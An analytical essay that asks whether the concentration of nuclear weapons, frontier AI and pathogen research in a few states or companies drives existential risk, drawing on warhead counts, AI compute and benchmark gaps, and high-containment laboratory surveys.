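# Few states, catastrophic technologies: does the concentration of nuclear, AI and biological capabilities drive existential risk?

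## What does the argument claim, and where does it come from?

Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and very capable artificial intelligence are among the few human creations that might end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Few states can make them. Nine have nuclear weapons, the United States and China lead in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day), and a limited but growing number of countries can do advanced work on dangerous pathogens. Some writers on catastrophe conclude from this that the danger comes chiefly from a handful of powerful states and the rivalry between them, and much less from humanity at large or a lone fanatic in a home laboratory.

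That view bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others:

1. Description: few states hold the capabilities that could cause a global catastrophe.
2. Cause: rivalry among those states is a main source of existential risk.
3. Comparison: a world with few holders is more dangerous than a world with many.

Counting can more or less settle the description, but the causal claim needs further evidence. If only nine states have nuclear weapons, then only those nine can start a nuclear war, whether or not they are rivals. A defender of the causal claim has to show that the rivalry itself adds danger, because hostile states build more, hurry more or misread each other more than the same states would on good terms. The comparison is harder still to establish, because it concerns how the total risk would change in a hypothetical world with more or fewer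 holders. We can't work that out by counting who causes today's risk.

The description and the causal claim can both be true while the comparison is false, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that only two states have a certain weapon, and that their hostility carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. All of the risk then comes from the few and from their rivalry, so the description and the causal claim are true. If twenty more states get the weapon, each far more cautious than the original pair but adding an independent 0.2 per cent, the yearly chance of catastrophe rises to just under 5 per cent, and the comparison is false. The result depends on how holders affect one another, and the comparison would be true if, for instance, the newcomers frightened the first two into settling their quarrel and added almost no danger of their own.

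Anyone who believes all three claims also faces an awkward fact: rivalry takes at least two. If rivalry is the main trouble, a single holder would have no rival to race or fight, and the causal claim then gives some reason to want fewer holders. (A single holder might be dangerous in other ways, of course.)

The comparison is still debated for AI in particular. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, examines the contest to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could match people across most intellectual work. It considers whether the greatest risk lies in the race itself, and also whether such AI would mainly "democratize destructive capabilities". A race between two governments is a different danger from thousands of people being able to do great damage, and a policy that eases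 one could worsen the other.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which covers outcomes that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People disagree about the second half. Bostrom later tied that potential to "technological maturity", the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. Cremer and Kemp (2021) point out in *Democratising Risk* that, by this standard, a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress would belong in the same class of disaster as extinction by nuclear war. The argument about states mostly doesn't depend on this dispute, because a war or a pandemic that killed everyone would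 count under any definition. But a permanent worldwide dictatorship would count only under the second half, and one might especially fear that outcome when very few people hold power.

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great harm worldwide, which humanity might still survive and recover from. In *The Era of Global Risk*, Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023) list several features of such an event, including a large and sudden fall in world population and the failure of critical global systems. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave billions alive. Showing that great-power rivalry makes nuclear war more likely therefore establishes a higher global catastrophic risk, but showing that it makes extinction more likely requires a further argument.

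Luke Kemp, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, doubts that any single event would take us that far. In his chapter on ecological breakdown in *The Era of Global Risk*, he imagines a chain of disasters instead. The world has warmed by 4°C, a hurricane strikes New York, and NATO begins spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. International tensions rise and a nuclear war breaks out. The nuclear winter disables the spraying system, so the survivors face rapid heating once the cold ends. Meanwhile, a modified smallpox virus has escaped from a hastily evacuated laboratory. Kemp calls the scenario speculative, and it is hardly evidence, but it illustrates what researchers mean by a risk factor, a condition such as great-power hostility that raises the chance of several catastrophes without being one itself.

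A holder is a state or other actor that can itself use or release a given catastrophic capability. Concentration means that few actors hold the capability. It can be measured by the number of holders or by their shares, and the two measures can give different impressions of how concentrated a capability is. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and almost 90 per cent of those weapons belong to the United States and Russia, as Florian Jehn (2026) notes in *Who shapes global risk?*. Spread, or horizontal proliferation, is the arrival of new holders. Build-up, or vertical proliferation, is the growth or improvement of a capability among existing holders. Build-up can increase danger even if no new holders appear. Kemp (2025) writes in *Goliath's Curse* that diplomacy begun in the 1980s cut nuclear stockpiles by around 80 per cent, but warns that they are now growing again.

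### From lone fanatics to institutions

The early literature on existential risk focused mostly on malice and mistakes by individuals, because it assumed that individuals would soon be able to end the world. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* (2003) that the risks may come "not primarily from national governments" but from individuals or small groups with advanced technology. Natalie Jones traces this history in her chapter "Beyond 'Error and Terror'", whose title borrows Rees's shorthand for mistakes, such as a virus leaking from a laboratory or a superintelligent machine being given badly chosen goals, and deliberate attacks.

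The philosopher Émile Torres took the study of intent furthest, with a thought experiment about a button that would instantly kill every human being. The agents to worry about are those who would press it. That rules out most terrorists, since a rebel who wants to free a country does not want everyone in it to die. Jehn summarises Torres's typology of those who remain: believers who want to hasten an apocalypse, people who would end suffering by killing everyone who can suffer, ecological extremists who think the planet would be better off without us, and some rampage killers. Torres (2016) also reckoned that accidents could be a greater threat than terror if enough people had such a button within reach.

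The difficulty is that hardly anyone is able to destroy humanity. Jehn cites a 2023 literature search in which Zachary Kallenborn and Gary Ackerman looked for groups with both the wish and the means to do so and found none. Even the wish is rarer than it looks. Rees pointed to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect behind the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, as a sign that private individuals might have the motivation and skills to threaten everyone. But Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members after the attack, concluded that they expected others to bring about the apocalypse and hoped to survive it and hold power in Japan.

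There is also a general reason to expect that a few powerful actors can pose more risk than many weak ones. Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps: the attacker has to find a method, make it work, test it, avoid capture and scale it up to the whole world. Resources improve the odds at each step, and these odds multiply because the attacker must succeed at every one. To take made-up figures, an actor with a one-in-ten chance at each of five steps succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, while one with an even chance at each succeeds about once in 32. Sandberg and Nelson add that this could change if technology makes the steps much easier. Jehn concludes that powerful institutions are a far greater threat than terrorist groups. I would treat that as a judgement about the present, since that is what the model supports.

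Powerful states, by contrast, are able to cause a global catastrophe but generally don't want to. Jehn grants that the institutions in question probably do not want to ruin the world, and says they accept the danger because they profit from it and have competitors. A catastrophe they caused would more likely come from accident, escalation or a failed gamble than from intent. The exception is a malevolent ruler. David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argued in 2020 that some of history's worst atrocities happened when people like Hitler and Stalin gained control of a state and so had both the intent and the capability. The President of the United States can order a nuclear strike without any adviser's consent, so control over these weapons can be concentrated within a state as well as among states.

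### Kemp's "Agents of Doom"

The best-known version of the case against institutions is Kemp's "Agents of Doom", a 2021 article for BBC Future. CSER, his own centre, identifies the source of the danger as "secretive, unchecked, power", whether the threat is nuclear weapons, climate change or a new technology. His 2023 chapter states the thesis most generally: "For all anthropogenic catastrophic hazards, the responsibility is concentrated". Kemp adds that the producers of these hazards have played a leading part in blocking society's attempts to respond.

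The evidence in that chapter is mostly about climate change. Ten countries account for over 75 per cent of cumulative carbon emissions, and the fossil fuel industry spent decades funding efforts to cast doubt on climate science. Emissions are a poor model for weapons, though. Warming depends on total emissions, so a country's share of emissions is a fair guide to its share of the warming. But a state with 2 per cent of the world's warheads and a bitter border dispute may account for far more than 2 per cent of the risk of nuclear war.

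Jones also uses climate change, but for a different purpose. She objects to treating it as a problem that everyone causes together, because the United States has produced around 25 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions since 1751 and Africa around 3 per cent, while poorer countries are more exposed to the harm. She wants researchers to ask also who drives the danger from nuclear weapons, biotechnology and AI, who benefits and who is harmed. She offers climate as a single case study and still sees a place for research on human error and terrorism. Her chapter gives a strong reason to care about how risk is distributed, but it does not show that concentration is more dangerous than the alternatives, because an unjust distribution could still be safer.

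Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* gives the argument a historical mechanism. Kemp defines a "Goliath" as a collection of hierarchies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour. Goliaths grow where resources are easy to loot, where people cannot easily leave, and where a few can monopolise the weapons. They also spread. According to *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp, the rise of one aggressive city-state would push its neighbours towards strongmen of their own, and arms races followed. *The people's history of collapse*, Jehn's summary of *Goliath's Curse*, gives a psychological explanation, which is that people who feel threatened become more open to authoritarian rule.

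This supports the causal claim, at least as a pattern in history, but offers much less support for the claim that a few holders are more dangerous than many. Kemp draws on a dataset of more than 300 states over 5,000 years, which can show how long states last (326 years on average) and what tends to precede their fall. Almost all of those states ended before anyone could destroy the world, so their histories cannot show whether two holders of such a power are worse than twenty. Also, in the story of the city-states, the danger grows as more of them arm.

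Kemp's remedy suggests that he is concerned with the concentration of decision-making power within a state rather than among states. He imagines a jury of randomly chosen citizens deciding whether to carry out the 1945 Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, and he told Wismayer that they would almost certainly have refused. Such a jury would change who makes the decision within a state without settling how many states should have the bomb.

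Kemp also doesn't mainly blame states. In August 2025 he blamed nuclear weapons, climate change and AI on "the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry" (Parr 2025, *History is best told as a story of organized crime*). The claim about states is narrower. Bess (2022), in *Introduction*, comes closer to it when he writes that nuclear weapons will remain an existential threat as long as nations compete for power and dominance. The narrower claim doesn't cover oil companies, so Kemp's evidence about their conduct doesn't support it. AI companies are harder to exclude, because they, not governments, build and run most frontier models. Calling the United States or China a holder of frontier AI assumes that the government could direct those companies, or take over their models, if it chose to.

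## How few states hold nuclear weapons and frontier AI?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 2026 yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that these states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Some 2,442 of the warheads are retired and waiting for dismantlement. The other 9,745 are in military stockpiles, available for use, and 4,012 of those are on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 are on ballistic missiles at high alert. Nearly all of these are Russian or American, and France and Britain keep smaller numbers on alert.

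The table gives the estimates of Kristensen and Korda for each state.

| State | Stockpile, Jan 2025 | Stockpile, Jan 2026 | Deployed, Jan 2026 | Total with retired, Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,796 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,770 | 5,042 |
| China | 600 | 620 | 34 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 290 | 280 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | 120 | 225 |
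| India | 180 | 190 | 12 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | 0 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| World | 9,614 | 9,745 | 4,012 | 12,187 |

The United States and Russia have almost 86 per cent of all nuclear warheads and about 83 per cent of those in stockpiles. To combine the number of holders and their shares in one figure, economists who study monopolies square each share, add up the squares, and divide one by the total. Nine equal arsenals would give 9 and a monopoly would give 1. The 2026 stockpiles give about 2.8, so they are roughly as concentrated as if three states held equal shares. North Korea has less than 1 per cent of the stockpiled warheads, but its 60 could still kill millions of people.

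The world total fell by 54 warheads in the year to January 2026 only because Russia and the United States were dismantling old ones. The stockpiles, which exclude those old warheads, grew by 131. Russia accounts for 91 of these, but that increase largely reflects a reassessment by SIPRI, so it is weak evidence of new Russian weapons. China added about 20, and India and North Korea about 10 each.

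China is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Even if it passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States now keeps in its stockpile. China's launchers have increased faster than its warheads, and Kristensen and Korda estimate that it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. France and Britain also plan increases. President Macron ordered more warheads in March 2026 and said that France would stop disclosing the size of its stockpile, and Britain raised its ceiling from 225 to 260 warheads in 2021. All of this build-up is in states that already have nuclear weapons, and their number has stayed at nine since North Korea's first test in 2006.

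These numbers are less certain than they look. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026, and the official declarations that came with it have stopped. In March the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that Russia had approximately 4,600 warheads in its stockpile. Kristensen and Korda think the number is closer to 4,400, a difference of about 200 warheads, which is more than India's entire arsenal.

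### Near-holders and hosts

The count of nine omits states that could build a bomb quickly if they decided to, an ability called nuclear latency. The main obstacle to a first weapon is usually obtaining the fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a civilian nuclear industry can give a state much of what it needs to produce it. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, while most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and a weapon typically needs about 90 per cent. Well over half of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is done by the time it reaches 5 per cent, because the plant has by then removed most of the uranium-238. Japan is the usual example of a latent state, as it has enrichment technology and tonnes of separated plutonium but no bomb.

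There is no agreed cut-off for latency, so latent states can't be counted as precisely as the nine holders. One state might need six months and another five years, and both would also need to design a working device and a way to deliver it. Latent states are not holders, since they have nothing to use yet, but the number of holders could rise within a few years of a political decision.

States that host another country's nuclear weapons are not holders, because they can't use the weapons alone. The United States keeps roughly 100 to 120 nuclear bombs at air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and possibly the United Kingdom. In a war, allied pilots could drop some of them from their own aircraft, but until then the US Air Force keeps custody of the bombs. Belarus may also be a host. Its president claims to have dozens of Russian weapons there, though Kristensen and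 Korda found no conclusive public evidence of the warheads as of January 2026.

Saudi Arabia's nuclear status is even less clear. After Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan in September 2025, the Pakistani defence minister suggested that his country's nuclear capabilities would be available to the Saudis, but he also reportedly said that nuclear weapons were "not on the radar". Britain, by contrast, has its own nuclear weapons but relies on the United States. Its submarines carry missiles from a pool shared with the US Navy, and its warhead is a modified American design.

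### Four ways to measure AI

States with frontier AI are harder to count than states with nuclear weapons. A state either has a working bomb or doesn't, and a bomb from 1960 would still destroy a city. The AI frontier keeps moving, and a country can be strong in one thing a leading model requires and weak in another. It therefore makes sense to measure chip making, compute, model training and the quality of the resulting models separately.

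Chip making is the most concentrated of these, and Taiwan leads it, ahead of the United States and China. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025. American companies design most of the chips, and Nvidia's alone provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. The research group Epoch AI estimates in its *Geopolitics of AI* series that Huawei, China's main alternative, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Taiwan makes the scarcest input but is not a leading developer of models, much as a country might export uranium without having nuclear weapons.

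Compute is the processing power that those chips supply. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where the chips had gone since 2022. It put 72 per cent of the compute in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. The same sum-of-squares calculation as before gives between 1.8 and 1.9 effective holders, however the other 18 per cent is divided. By this measure, compute is more concentrated among states than nuclear warheads are.

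Ownership is concentrated too. By tracking purchases of the main chip brands, Epoch AI found that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The similar figure of 72 per cent measures where the chips are, not who owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google alone at about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent.

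The estimates of 5 and 10 per cent differ because the ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate make up roughly a third of China's total compute, and because the two rest on different data. Both methods convert various chips into H100-equivalents using their peak speeds, although real performance varies with the job. Neither method measures who uses the chips, and a company can rent a machine in another country through a cloud service, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out. Chinese developers make significant use of this. Moonshot, a Beijing company, expects the time between its major models to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

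Model training is also concentrated almost entirely in two countries. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models and finds that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. The number of models is a little more dispersed. Stanford HAI lists 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. But South Korea's five don't make it a third holder of frontier AI, because researchers pick notable models by hand, for historical significance or citations as well as for performance.

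### How far behind is China?

The two countries look much closer on model quality. Stanford HAI compared them using Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. In March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford reports the difference as 2.7 per cent and concludes that the performance gap has "effectively closed".

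That percentage means little, because the zero point of a chess-style rating is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would shrink the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing any of the predictions. The 39-point difference is informative. By the standard formula, it means that voters would prefer the American model's answer about 56 per cent of the time. This small lead measures voters' preferences on mostly everyday requests, and Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that high scores partly reflect adaptation to the website.

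The gap between Chinese and American models is larger on harder tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to publish, it was roughly level with American models about two months old. On CAISI's own set, which overlapped with DeepSeek's but included private tests, it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent on a mathematics competition, compared with 100 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44 per cent, compared with 78, on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language.

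CAISI combined the results using a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The chance of success depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty. On this scale GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead, which means it had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, which matters because an American agency might have reasons to find an American lead. Epoch AI found a similar result with its own index, on which every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

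Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, cast doubt on these estimates. It beat the leading American models in a ranking of front-end coding and "all but erased" the US lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that it had overturned the conventional estimate of a six- to eight-month lag, as Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports. But in British and American government tests of hacking tasks, it performed significantly below the best American models, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The hacking result should carry more weight than the coding ranking in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

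Later figures show the gap both narrowing and widening. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6 per cent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily, part of the Chinese state press, put it at around 3 per cent in October in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). By late November, Ahmed (2026) was describing a widening gap in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, with a possible lag of up to nine months, partly because of tighter export controls. These percentages are not directly comparable with Stanford's 2.7 because they measure different things. A lag of between four and nine months fits most of the evidence, though Kimi K3 showed that it can briefly be much shorter on some tasks. These estimates cover only models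 that outsiders can test, so a company with a stronger in-house model could be further ahead than outsiders can measure.

### Unequal compute, similar models

Rapid growth in training compute partly explains how China could be only about seven months behind the United States with a seventh of its compute. The compute behind the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), although data on the newest models are thin. At that pace, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute has what the leader had about 15 to 17 months earlier. So even if national compute alone determined the lag, we should expect China to be only about a year and a half behind. The observed lag is about half that, and growth in compute doesn't explain the difference.

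One reason is that most compute doesn't go into frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta) together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest went to other cloud customers, to the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and to many smaller uses. A Chinese laboratory competes with OpenAI's share of American compute rather than with the national total. OpenAI had around 1.7 million H100-equivalents, not far from the roughly 2 million that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies for the whole of China. The comparison still favours OpenAI, because China's supply has to serve several laboratories and all other users.

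Developers that are behind can also catch up through distillation, in which they collect a stronger model's answers and train their own model to imitate them. This costs far less than discovering the same abilities from scratch. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found increasingly sophisticated use of American models for distillation. Because the method needs a stronger model to imitate, it helps explain why China stays close but gives much less reason to expect it to pull ahead.

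Chinese companies short of the best chips have also concentrated on cheaper models built with what the German broadcaster DW calls "good enough" technology. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability on five of seven benchmarks.

Compute still matters because it also determines how many copies of a model a country can run. If two states had equally good models, but one could run seven times as many copies for weapons research or hacking, that state would have a large advantage. Epoch AI estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The number of states holding frontier AI is two if the danger lies in having a sufficiently capable model at all, but closer to one if it lies in large-scale use, where the United States is well ahead.

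### States or companies?

Frontier AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who has it. Companies produced almost 92 per cent of the notable models of 2025, by Stanford HAI's count, and universities produced one model out of 95. Frontier AI appears much less concentrated when counted by company instead of by country. In March 2026, four American developers (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) were within 25 points of one another on Stanford HAI's Arena figures, with Alibaba and DeepSeek not far below.

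AI companies also don't necessarily own the computers they use, whereas a nuclear power would be very unlikely to lease its missile silos to a rival. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their compute, and in 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre from xAI, a competitor, according to Epoch AI.

Governments own and control nuclear warheads. Their armed forces guard them, and a political leader, or someone acting under that leader's authority, gives the order to fire. Private contractors build many of the parts but cannot launch the weapons. Even a close ally's air force has no independent control over the American bombs in Europe.

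Governments have less influence over AI laboratories than over nuclear weapons. In the United States, CAISI is the industry's main government contact for testing and joint research on commercial AI. This gives officials knowledge and some leverage, but testing arrangements don't empower them to order that a model be used or switched off. The US government has stronger powers in other areas, such as export controls on chips. China's government has a broader legal claim on its companies, because a 2017 law obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. But a duty to help when asked still falls short of the day-to-day command that a government has over its missile crews.

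An AI laboratory can use its model at any time without asking permission. It can also give the model to others by publishing its weights, whereas no arms manufacturer could decide to give its warheads away. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of launching it, and Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been only about four months behind closed ones in 2026.

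Companies are therefore the direct holders of frontier AI today. Speaking of two states, the United States and China, is still reasonable shorthand in discussions of chips, war or diplomacy. It is misleading in discussions of competition, because Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI would still be racing one another if the two countries settled their differences.

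## Is the ability to engineer a pandemic confined to a few states?

The claim that only a few states hold catastrophic capabilities is weakest for biology. A first nuclear weapon requires fissile material that is hard to produce, and a frontier AI model requires thousands of chips that come almost entirely from one company's factories. Work on pathogens requires no comparably scarce input. Its knowledge and equipment are dual-use, meaning that the same people and machines that could help make a weapon also develop vaccines and diagnose infections. Most countries have at least some of this knowledge and equipment, as do universities, hospitals and private companies.

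Most countries may not be able to engineer a pandemic. Someone would have to deliberately create a pathogen and have it spread around the world, and nobody is known to have done this. Most nuclear powers showed they had the bomb by testing one, and outsiders can try an AI model themselves. There is no similar public proof that a country could engineer a pandemic, so any estimate of who could do it must rely on indirect evidence.

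### Counting laboratories

Analysts usually start by counting high-containment laboratories. American guidelines define four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for pathogens that can travel through the air and may kill. Level 4, or BSL-4, is for those that also have no available vaccine or treatment. A BSL-4 laboratory is airtight, filters the air it releases, and may require its staff to wear full-body suits.

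*Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, lists 19 countries and Taiwan as having working BSL-4 laboratories, and four more countries as building or planning them. King's College London's *Global BioLabs Report 2023* (2023) counts 69 laboratories in 27 countries: 51 operating, three under construction and 15 planned. The country totals differ mainly because the 27 include countries whose first laboratory was not yet operating. GAO took its count from the Global BioLabs project's online map, so the two counts are not independent.

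A global survey of BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratories, published by Muluneh and colleagues in the *Journal of Public Health* in 2025, provides a third and still higher count. It found 110 BSL-4 laboratories in 34 countries, according to Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026) in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*. They contrast this with a World Health Organization figure of 43.

Counts can diverge this much because no authority keeps a register. An expert cited in *Cyber-biological convergence* pointed out that there is no official international database of BSL-4 laboratories and that governments have no duty to acknowledge them. Researchers also have to decide what qualifies, since countries require different walls, filters and working practices for maximum containment, and a looser definition would produce a higher count. The Global BioLabs team applied the WHO's criteria,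 searched websites and scientific papers, and then contacted laboratories to confirm its findings.

Counts of BSL-4 laboratories can depend as much on whether they include unfinished buildings as on the definition they use. For the United States in 2008, Garbuglia and colleagues cite one count of 12 and another, by GAO, of five, a discrepancy they find worrying. Three of the 12 were under construction and two were unconfirmed, so the counts of working laboratories may have differed by as little as two, at seven and five.

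The figures for BSL-3 are even less certain. Muluneh and colleagues found 3,515 such laboratories in 149 countries. According to *The Role of BSL-3 Laboratories in Pandemic Preparedness*, an earlier survey by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found them in only 57. CSET searched for laboratories that appeared in scientific papers. As it acknowledges in *Mapping Biosafety Level 3 Laboratories by Publications*, this method misses many laboratories that diagnose disease and rarely publish, such as tuberculosis laboratories in Kyrgyzstan and Zambia.

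BSL-3 laboratories look much more concentrated when measured by share. The United States has 47 per cent of those that Muluneh and colleagues found. By the sum-of-squares method used above for warheads and compute, that share alone limits the number of effective holders to at most about 4.5, however widely the rest are spread. This is not very reassuring, because a pathogen needs to escape from only one laboratory, so the count of 149 countries is more relevant to accidents.

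Garbuglia and colleagues cite a review of 309 laboratory infections and escapes between 2000 and 2021, eight of them fatal. In 2003 the SARS virus infected laboratory workers in Singapore, Taiwan and China. In 2019 a veterinary institute in Lanzhou, in north-western China, used expired disinfectant and released bacteria that infected more than 10,000 people. None of these accidents started a pandemic or involved an engineered pathogen, but they show that an institution can release something dangerous without meaning to. Safeguards are uneven. Only one of the 27 countries in the Global BioLabs report had a comprehensive law on dual-use research.

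### Why laboratories are a poor guide to weapons

Counting laboratories shows where people can study certain pathogens safely, but most of that work has nothing to do with weapons. Of the 66 BSL-4 laboratories whose owners King's College London could identify, 41 were government public health laboratories, 13 were mainly for defence, ten were run by universities and two were private. About half of the laboratories of known size had less floor space than a tennis court. In George Mason University's *A New Interactive Map Reveals Where the Deadliest Germs Are Studied* (2021), Gregory Koblentz, who helped to create the map, calls it a "misperception" that these are mostly top-secret military sites.

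Gabon, for example, has a working BSL-4 laboratory, and nobody seriously suspects it of having a weapons programme. North Korea has no such laboratory on the map, yet the US government accuses it of running a weapons programme. Containment protects laboratory staff and people nearby, so a government that cared little about their safety could do without much of it.

Some of the riskiest research also takes place in laboratories below BSL-4. In Popular Science's *Regardless of COVID-19's origins, experts say it's time to tighten up biosecurity*, Filippa Lentzos, Koblentz's partner on the map, said that BSL-4 laboratories are "the very tip of the iceberg". The King's College team found 57 laboratories that describe themselves as "BSL-3+", a label with no agreed international meaning. Scientists have used such laboratories to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus and to test whether changes to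 a pathogen make it more transmissible. The Biological Weapons Convention's voluntary annual information exchanges ask states to declare their BSL-4 laboratories, but not their BSL-3+ ones.

Counting countries with BSL-3 laboratories doesn't solve the problem, because laboratories at the same level do very different things, as Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* points out. One may only test patients' samples while another alters viruses. The count therefore overstates how many countries have a relevant capability and may still miss the countries that matter most.

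### What states and terrorists have done

The largest known biological weapons programme belonged to a superpower, the Soviet Union. The Soviet government was one of the three official keepers of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons, but it secretly expanded its programme after signing. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in the programme, many of them for a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

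The Soviet case is good evidence that a powerful state can run an enormous programme in breach of a treaty and hide most of it for years. It is weaker evidence about the ability to cause a pandemic. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, which is one reason the leak killed dozens of people rather than millions. Michael Montague of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security notes in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* that weapons programmes have often preferred agents that do not spread, because an army can control them better. The Soviet Union also worked on contagious diseases, including smallpox. Still, some states that have had biological weapons may not have been able to cause a global pandemic.

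The US government believes that some states still have biological weapons programmes. In its April 2025 report on arms control compliance, the State Department concluded that North Korea has "a dedicated, national-level offensive" programme and has had biological weapons capabilities since at least the 1960s (Radio Free Asia, *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program*, 2025). It also raised concerns about research in Russia and Iran, and about Chinese military work on toxins (The Washington Times, 2025). In an edition of the same report two decades earlier, it accused Russia of maintaining an offensive programme in violation of the convention (Arms Control Association, 2005).

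These are one government's accusations about its adversaries, and they rest largely on secret intelligence. The 2005 edition appeared during a public row over whether the intelligence had ever supported American claims about a biological programme in Cuba. Two years earlier, the United States had invaded Iraq partly over biological weapons that turned out not to exist. The charges against Russia and North Korea are plausible, particularly given the Soviet history. But even if all four accusations are right, we still wouldn't know which of these states could start a pandemic.

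Terrorists have a much poorer record. The sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained scientists and several years to work with little police interference. Its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. Members once sprayed anthrax over a Tokyo neighbourhood, but their strain was harmless. Aum did far more damage with sarin, a chemical weapon. Its failures with biological weapons suggest that money and qualifications are not enough, although one group's experience more than thirty years ago can't establish how hard the task is now.

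The worst biological attack by an individual in recent decades probably came from inside a state laboratory. In autumn 2001, anthrax letters sent to American senators and news organisations killed five people and infected 17 more. The FBI's suspect was Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the army's Fort Detrick laboratory in Maryland, who killed himself in 2008, as the South China Morning Post recounts. Ivins never stood trial, so the case remains unproven. If the FBI was right, the attacker was a lone individual whose ability to carry out the attack came from a government's research, rather than a state or an amateur in a garage.

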